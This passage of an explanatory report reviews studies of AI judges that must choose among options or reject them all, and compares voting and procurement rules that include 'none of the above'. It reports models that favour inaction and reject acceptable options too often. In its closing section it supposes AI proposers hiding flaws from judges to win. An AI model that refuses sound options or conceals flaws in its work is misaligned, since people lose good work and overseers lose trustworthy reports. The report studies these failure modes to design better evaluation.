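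| Model | Picked a wrong option when nothing was right (pool / printed "none") | Chose "none" when a right answer was listed (pool / printed "none") |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% / 10% | 20% / 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% / 12% | 14% / 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 52% | 0% / 11% |

Every model picked fewer wrong options when "none" was printed as an option, but all except Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the eleven, also chose "none" wrongly more often. The printed option may not explain the whole difference, because the two formats also differ in how many options the model has to consider. Even so, a hospital that only tells an AI judge it may reject both plans could get far fewer rejections than one that lists "neither plan" beside plan A and plan B.

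### Does a penalty help?

AI models sometimes choose a bad option when they should reject them all, even if wrong choices are penalised. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models 1,118 maths questions with the correct option removed. They told the models that a correct answer scored 4, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0, and that they should abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time.

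Lack of knowledge explains little of this error. Kim and Jung also analyzed just the questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run, when the right option was included. Without that option, GPT-5 picked a wrong answer on 10.2% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

Changing the penalty had almost no effect. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, GPT-5-mini's error rates on questions it had reliably solved were 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2%. But these penalties may be too small to matter. As with the critic's bounty and penalty, the model should answer only above a break-even level of confidence, which with a reward of 4 is just 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties. A model that is 60% sure of a wrong answer should therefore give it at all three penalties. So the test can't show whether a model ignores the penalty or is too confident for the penalty to deter it.

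Telling models that every option might be wrong made a much bigger difference. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved when it was given the scoring rule alone, but on only 9.1% with the explicit instruction. The hospital should therefore tell its judge that both plans may be unacceptable, rather than expect it to work this out from the rewards.

The models probably do best on maths here too. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% on the maths questions, though the two sets also differ in the number of options. Kim and Jung tested abstention only on questions with no right answer, so a model that always abstained would have got a perfect score.

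### Do newer models know when to reject?

Two other studies of recent models measured both kinds of error, with very different results. In *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), models read an excerpt from an American court opinion and chose the legal holding for which the court had cited an earlier case. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Models could also choose a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right.

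Demir compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When none of the listed holdings was right, the ordinary models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, a decision model released by the company TypeSafe in September 2026, did so 30% of the time. But Jev also rejected 26% of the lists that contained the right holding, while no ordinary model rejected more than 8%.

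Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 questions from research papers on the Arctic. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer and one that replaced it with another wrong option. Both versions offered "I abstain from answering". Eight models answered each version three times. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the correct answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. After correcting for the number of tests, Wilcox and colleagues found a clear rise in only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each by about 11 points.

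The last column below uses these rates to work out how often a rejection would be correct if half of all lists contained no right answer:

| Model and test | Rejects when nothing is right | Rejects when a right answer is listed | Rejections that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, court opinions | 62% | 4% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, court opinions | 19% | 3% | 88% |
| Jev, court opinions | 70% | 26% | 73% |
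| ChatGPT Astra, Arctic research | 74% | 63% | 54% |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the models, but it shows why a high rejection rate doesn't mean a judge rejects when it should. ChatGPT Astra rejects most often in this table, and its rejections are the least informative. Claude Haiku 5.5's rejections are usually right, but it accepts so readily that an acceptance would only lower the chance that nothing on the list was right from 50% to 45%.

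ChatGPT Astra's result isn't necessarily a failure of judgement. "I abstain from answering" can mean that every option is wrong or that the model doesn't know, and the questions were obscure. The model also had the highest overall score of the eight and was the most accurate when it did answer. But the ambiguity would matter to the hospital, as it did with shoppers who walked away from a hard choice. An AI judge should have separate options for "neither plan is acceptable", which is a reason to reject both plans, and "I can't tell", which is a reason to test the backup.

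Using a second judge can also help. In Demir's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of cases. Accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed cut this to 9.4%. But the share of cases sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3% to 12.7%. A second judge helps only when it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example Demir prints, all six ordinary models chose the same wrong holding, but three of the four decision models rejected the list.

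### From answering questions to judging answers

Models may behave differently when they evaluate what others have written, as a judge of plans does, than when they answer questions themselves. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends.

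When the models answered the questions directly, they often called both sides debatable. When they compared two written answers, one for each side, they picked a winner much more often, even though the instructions allowed a tie. Judges also declared ties at about the same rate regardless of which models had debated. A model's balanced answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence that it will be balanced as a judge.

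Radharapu and colleagues also report that models don't take a neutral position unless the prompt offers one. Their evidence is an early trial with GPT-4o alone, after which they gave every model a neutral option. The finding is consistent with the results for a printed "none" option, but a trial of one model is weak evidence about models in general.

A tie doesn't mean that judges rejected both answers. When judges scored each answer separately, they often gave equal marks because both were well argued. Two polished hospital plans might also tie because both are well argued, not because of the untested backup.

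A judge could apply an absolute bar by scoring each plan separately and rejecting every plan below a certain score, but models tend to give high scores even to weaker answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models score answers to 5,000 prompts. They often gave the preferred answers more than 8 out of 10, and the rejected answers only slightly less. If the hospital set the bar at 7, both plans would probably pass. The scores also changed when a model scored the same answer again.

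Comparing answers directly is better for finding the best one, but it doesn't test whether any of them is good enough. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When the same judge had to choose the better answer, it almost always picked one. The hospital could first use a list of specific tests to decide whether each plan is acceptable, then compare the plans that pass to choose among them.

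### A preference for doing nothing

Other evidence suggests that AI judges might reject too much. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models and a representative sample of 285 Americans 22 dilemmas, some of which set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, favouring inaction even when acting would do more good. The researchers found the bias again in two further studies, one using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

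Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might say no to both "Should the hospital replace its record system?" and "Should the hospital keep its record system?" The judge's owner can check for this by asking both questions and treating matching answers as inconclusive.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training is the likely source of both biases. Góral and colleagues suspected that the same kind of training makes models too willing to pick an option. Both could be right, since a chatbot could learn to pick one option when asked for A or B, and to advise against a risky action when asked whether to take it. An AI judge might then approve a bad plan when asked which of two is better and reject a good one when asked whether to go ahead.

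### What happens to "both are bad" votes

The Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, has collected absolute verdicts on a large scale. Visitors to its website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, *a* and *b*:

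$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

The ranking code that Arena's researchers released in its early years counted a "both are bad" vote as an ordinary tie, worth half a win to each model. If model A gets 40 votes out of 100, model B gets 20, and the other 40 are ties, A's share is 60% whether those 40 voters liked both answers or neither. The voting data that the researchers published did record the two kinds of tie separately. Arena has since revised its methods, so it may now treat these votes differently.

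Like a forced choice between two plans, the formula can't show whether any option is acceptable, because its predictions wouldn't change if every model became worse by the same amount. One remedy would be to add an imaginary competitor that represents a barely acceptable answer, and to count each "both are bad" vote as a win for it over both models. People would usually find a model's answers unacceptable if it rated below this competitor, even if it ranked above every other model. The old record system serves the same purpose when the hospital lists it as a candidate.

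### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether a judge would reject two long plans because of a flaw they share. In a multiple-choice question, each wrong option is usually wrong in its own way, and the model can often work out the right answer. The hospital's two plans share a flaw that neither mentions. An exam answer is also either right or wrong, but whether to reject a plan depends on what would happen next.

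The results suggest how a judge might fail, since a model that often fails to notice that the right answer is missing from a list of short options seems unlikely to do better with forty pages of text. But long plans also give a judge more to check, and an AI judge with access to the hospital's logs, or permission to run a test restore, could learn things that a model answering an exam question can't. The error rates above therefore don't estimate how often a judge would miss the backup.

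A direct experiment would use realistic pairs of plans, with a flaw planted in both plans, one plan or neither. Human and AI judges would each see a pair under one of three rules: choose a plan, choose a plan or reject both, or choose between the two plans and a described status quo. The researchers would need to know the value of each plan and of the status quo to tell when rejection was correct. They could use simulated projects, or software changes that they can run.

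The design should also vary how hard the plans are to compare. If judges reject sound pairs more often when the trade-off is difficult, but don't reject pairs with a shared flaw any more often than sound ones, they are using the reject-all option to avoid choosing. Asking judges for their reasons would help distinguish rejections that avoid a choice from those that catch the flaw, since a judge who rejects both plans for being too expensive hasn't found the backup problem.

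Such a study would need to be fairly large to detect small effects. Suppose judges reject 20% of sound pairs. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, about 80 independent judgements of each kind of pair would be enough to detect a rise to 40% when the plans share a flaw. Detecting a rise to 25%, about the size of the average shift in the Arctic test, would take about 1,100 of each.

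## What happened where voters and buyers could reject everyone?

Voters and government buyers have used reject-all options for decades in real elections, awards and contract decisions. The rules differ most in what happens when "none" comes first. In India and Nevada, a candidate still takes the seat, while under other rules nobody wins.

### A vote that can't stop anyone

Indian voters have had a "None of the Above" button, or NOTA, since 2013. They could previously cast a blank paper ballot, but electronic voting machines removed that option, and a civil liberties group asked the Supreme Court to restore it. The court ordered the button for all state and national elections. Officials count and publish the NOTA votes, but the candidate with the most votes wins even if NOTA gets more.

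Nevada has offered "None of These Candidates" in statewide races since the 1970s, but the option cannot win. In the 2014 Democratic primary for governor, "none" came first with about 30% of the vote. Robert Goodman, who had about 25%, became the nominee and lost heavily in November.

Ujhelyi, Chatterjee and Szabó (2020), in *None Of The Above*, studied what Indian voters who chose NOTA would have done without that option. Because Indian states vote in different years, they first compared changes in turnout between states that already had NOTA and states that didn't. Across 25 states, NOTA was associated with a rise in turnout of about 3 percentage points. In a narrower comparison that followed the same constituencies in five states, the estimated rise was 1.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

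Ujhelyi and colleagues then modeled how different groups of voters value each candidate, NOTA and staying at home. Because ballots are secret, they inferred these preferences from constituency results and census data, much as economists infer shoppers' tastes from sales. They then removed NOTA from the model in 520 constituencies and kept the candidates the same. In the average constituency, 68% of NOTA voters would have stayed at home. The rest would have spread their votes over many candidates, and the winner would have changed in only two constituencies.

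"None of the above" (NOTA) won 1.5% of the vote on average, and 11% in one place. The number of candidates fell by about three from an average of 11, but those who no longer ran seem to have been independents and small-party candidates. Ujhelyi and colleagues found no clear change in the number of serious candidates or in how close the elections were. They didn't measure whether parties chose better people.

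One of their estimates suggests that a binding right to reject everyone might not have changed much either, because voters preferred candidates with criminal cases against them, especially serious ones, other things being equal.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court questioned whether NOTA had improved voters' choice, noting that it had had little impact on which candidates parties put forward, according to Vision IAS's *Supreme Court questions the effectiveness of the NOTA none of the above* (2026). The court was hearing a challenge to the rule that a sole candidate wins without a poll, which leaves voters no chance to choose NOTA. At an earlier hearing it had suggested that such a candidate should need a minimum share of the vote, as Vision IAS's *SC Asks Centre to Consider Mandating Minimum Vote Percentage for Uncontested Elections* (2025) reports. That minimum would be an absolute threshold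 for cases where voters have no rival to compare the candidate with.

Even a symbolic option can keep weak opinions out of the result. Ujhelyi and colleagues estimate that, if India made voting compulsory, a quarter of the people who now abstain would choose NOTA. Without NOTA, compulsory voting would change the winner in 50% more constituencies. An AI judge is like a compulsory voter because it has to answer whenever asked. On a panel of judges, a "neither" vote would at least keep a judge with no real preference from tipping the choice between plans A and B.

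### Debian puts the bar inside the count

Members of Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, vote by ranking options (Debian, 2022). "None of the above" is the default option on nearly every ballot. Under Debian's constitution, an option that fails to beat the default can't win, even if it beats every rival.

Suppose 100 members of the hospital's staff vote on the two plans under these rules:

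- 35 rank plan A first, plan B second and none last.
- 40 rank plan B first, none second and plan A last.
- 25 rank none first, plan A second and plan B last.

The count then has three steps:

1. **Quorum.** Enough voters must rank a plan above none. Debian's minimum is 1.5 times the square root of the number of members, or 15 here. Plan A has 35 such voters and plan B has 75, so both stay in.
2. **Majority.** More voters must rank a plan above none than below it. Plan A loses to none by 65 to 35 and drops out. Plan B beats none by 75 to 25.
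3. **Comparison.** The remaining options face each other in pairs. Only plan B and none are left, so plan B wins.

With more options, the last step can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Debian then discards the weakest defeat, repeatedly if necessary, until the circle breaks.

Under a forced choice, plan A would have won by 60 to 40, although 65 of the 100 voters consider it unacceptable. Debian can also require a larger majority for more serious decisions. A change to its constitution has to beat the default by three to one, a requirement plan B would barely meet.

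Now suppose that, before the vote, someone reports that nobody has ever restored the backup. Of the 35 people who had ranked none last, 30 move it to first place and leave the rest of their ranking alone:

| Comparison | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A against plan B | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| Plan A against none | 35–65 | 5–95 |
| Plan B against none | 75–25 | 45–55 |

The news has no effect on the comparison between the plans, but both now fail the majority test and none wins.

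Voters can also misuse the bar. In *About the “condorcet” votes*, Hertzog (2006) objected to a fellow Debian developer's ballot that ranked the default second, right after the voter's favourite. He thought this too strong because it meant "My option or none". If plan A's 35 supporters had done the same on the original ballots, plan B would have lost to "none" by 60 to 40, and the hospital would have rejected a plan that 75 people found acceptable. A group of AI judges that favoured one proposer could block its rival in the same way.

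When "none of the above" wins the election for Debian's leader, the project repeats the whole procedure, including nominations. Even a sole candidate must beat "none of the above". Chris Lamb, the only candidate in 2018, did so by 315 votes to 14, according to Debian's *Graphical rendering of the results*.

Debian makes an exception for the chair of its technical committee. The members elect the chair from among themselves, with no default option. Every member is automatically a candidate, so a repeated vote would offer the same people again. The hospital would face a similar problem if it reran its contest with the same AI systems and gave them no new information.

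### The Hugo Awards of 2015

The World Science Fiction Society (WSFS, 2024) lists "No Award" in every category of the final ballot for its annual Hugo Awards. If "No Award" wins a category, nobody gets that year's prize in that category.

In 2015 a campaign called Sad Puppies published a list of nominees for 15 of the 16 Hugo Award categories. Brad Torgersen, one of its leaders, complained that the awards had come to favour literary works over entertainment, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hugo Awards*. Each member could nominate up to five works per category, and most members' nominations were widely scattered, so a minority that nominated from the same list could fill a category. Supporters of this list and a related one filled several.

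The wider membership then voted for No Award in five categories. The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Award Winners Announced* (2015) notes that this equalled the total for the whole earlier history of the awards, and that the last case had been in 1977. Sasquan's *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015), from the convention that ran the vote, gives the first preferences:

| Category | No Award | Leading finalist |
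|---|---|---|
| Best Related Work | 66% | 12% |
| Best Novella | 65% | 10% |
| Best Short Story | 58% | 17% |
| Best Editor, Short Form | 55% | 18% |
| Best Editor, Long Form | 51% | 25% |

The same voters used No Award sparingly in other categories. In Best Novel, only 5% put it first. In Best Novelette, it led on first preferences, 1,732 to 1,700, but lost 2,618 to 2,078 to a story from outside the campaign after votes for eliminated works moved to voters' next choices. From the Heart of Europe's *Hugo Awards 2015* (2015) points out that no Puppy nominee beat No Award outside the film and television categories.

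These voters were willing to reject a whole category, and they did so selectively. But the figures don't show that the rejected works were bad. A member who liked a story could have ranked No Award above it to punish the campaign, and in Best Editor, Long Form, almost half the voters ranked one of the finalists first.

### When to apply the bar

The Hugo count applies its bar at a different point from Debian's. It first eliminates the weakest options one at a time, which can include No Award, and transfers their votes to the voters' next choices. It then compares only the provisional winner with No Award, using all the ballots.

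With the hospital's original ballots, none has the fewest first preferences and goes out first. Its 25 votes pass to plan A, which beats plan B by 60 to 40. But plan A then loses the final comparison with none by 65 to 35, so the hospital gets no plan. The same ballots therefore produce three different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Plan A |
| Debian: bar first, then comparison | Plan B |
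| Hugo Awards: comparison first, then bar | None |

If the voters are right about which plans are acceptable, the forced choice results in a bad plan and the Hugo rule results in a false rejection. A judge who can reject everything should therefore test every plan for acceptability, not just the one that wins the comparison.

### Fixing the nominations instead

Voting No Award couldn't restore the works that the campaign had pushed off the ballot. After the ceremony, io9's *This Is What The 2015 Hugo Ballot Should Have Been* (2015) used the nomination figures to list some of them. Members couldn't vote for these works, so their writers lost their chance of a prize that year.

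The mass rejection didn't end the trouble at once. In 2016, No Award won two more categories and finished above at least one finalist in 11 of the other 14, according to The Hugo Awards' *2016 Hugo Awards*.

The society also changed how it chooses finalists. Worldcon 75's *2017 Hugo report #2* (2017) describes the first year under the new rules, which raised the number of finalists from five to six while still letting members nominate only five. A new count also gives each member one point per category, split equally among the works on that member's list. Each round compares the two works with the fewest points and eliminates the one on fewer members' lists. Its share of each member's point then passes to the works remaining on that member's list.

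If 500 people nominate the same five works, each work starts with only 100 points, whereas under the old count each would have had 500 nominations. Works from the list therefore tend to be compared with one another for elimination. A campaign can still get something onto the ballot, but taking every place is much harder.

The hospital could borrow this idea when it invites plans. If it can study only four, it could count all plans from copies of one model as a single entry, so they don't crowd out the others. This would help only if another proposer had a plan without the flaw.

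Even within the society, what happens when "None of the Above" wins a site vote depends on the convention. If it wins the vote on a future world convention, the members' business meeting picks a site and may ignore the usual limits on eligible places. If it wins the vote on the North American convention, which takes place when the world convention is outside North America, the society holds no North American convention that year and refunds the advance fees. A bid committee that expects the business meeting to choose it anyway therefore has little reason to worry about "None of the Above" winning the world convention vote, but it gains nothing if the North American convention is cancelled.

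### Cancelling a tender

Public buyers can often reject every bid, but usually only for certain reasons. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most buying by the US government, has long required a "compelling reason" to cancel a sealed-bid contest after officials open the bids. Such reasons include unreasonable prices in every acceptable bid and evidence that the bidders colluded. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, and agencies adopted new text before the formal rule-making was complete, so buyers must check which version applies.

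There are good reasons to restrict a buyer's power to reject every bid. Once officials have opened the bids, firms can learn what their rivals offered. A buyer that could cancel freely might keep cancelling until a favoured firm won. Firms may not bid again after spending money on a tender that was cancelled.

Starting again also costs the buyer money. Suppose the hospital's lowest bid is £10 million, and its own engineers think £9 million would be fair. A second tender would take £200,000 of staff time and four months, during which the failing record system would cost £150,000 a month. Starting again would therefore cost £800,000, and the hospital would gain only if the new lowest bid were below £9.2 million. Like a reserve price, the engineers' estimate protects the hospital only if the hospital is prepared to bear this cost.

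Whether the price falls that far depends on who bids the second time. The economists Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi studied this in Japanese government construction, where officials keep a secret maximum price and ask the same firms to bid again if every bid exceeds it. The lowest bidder in the first round was nearly always lowest again in the second, even when the first-round gap was tiny. If the firms had been competing, either of two nearly tied bidders could have been lowest the second time, so Kawai and Nakabayashi concluded that many firms had agreed in advance who would win. They identified about 1,000 firms whose bids didn't fit honest competition, and these firms had won close to a fifth of the projects.

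Their evidence shows who wins the second round, but not how much buyers save by cancelling. It suggests that a hidden agreement can survive a new round among the same bidders. AI proposers that share a mistake could repeat it even without an agreement, unless the hospital explains why it rejected their plans or invites a system that can test the backup.

### What carries over to AI proposers

The counting rules apply most directly to AI-generated plans because they concern the judges. The Debian count works the same way regardless of who ranks the plans or whether people or AI systems wrote them.

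The effect on proposers is harder to transfer to AI. A politician may dislike losing votes to NOTA even after winning the seat, and a construction firm has to think about the next contract. An AI proposer rewarded only for winning lacks these incentives, so a symbolic "neither" vote would give it no more reason to mention the backup than a forced choice does. In India, even politicians with reputations to protect seem to have responded little to NOTA.

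Unlike election officials, however, the hospital can decide how much each result is worth to the proposers. It could go ahead with plan A and still reduce the winner's reward according to the share of judges who voted "neither". This would give proposers a reason to remove flaws that the judges can see. It would also give them a stronger reason to hide other flaws, unless the hospital rewarded them for reporting those.

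Rejection also affects who takes part. In India, some minor candidates seem to have stayed out once NOTA was available, and a firm may stop bidding after a cancelled tender wastes its work. AI systems submit plans when someone runs them, and another draft costs little, so frequent rejections needn't reduce how many take part. The hospital still has to pay for testing the new plans and spend more months on the old system.

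The Hugo voters also knew what they were rejecting before they voted, because the campaign had published its list and the press had covered it. The hospital's judge lacks that advantage, because nobody has told the judge about the backup.
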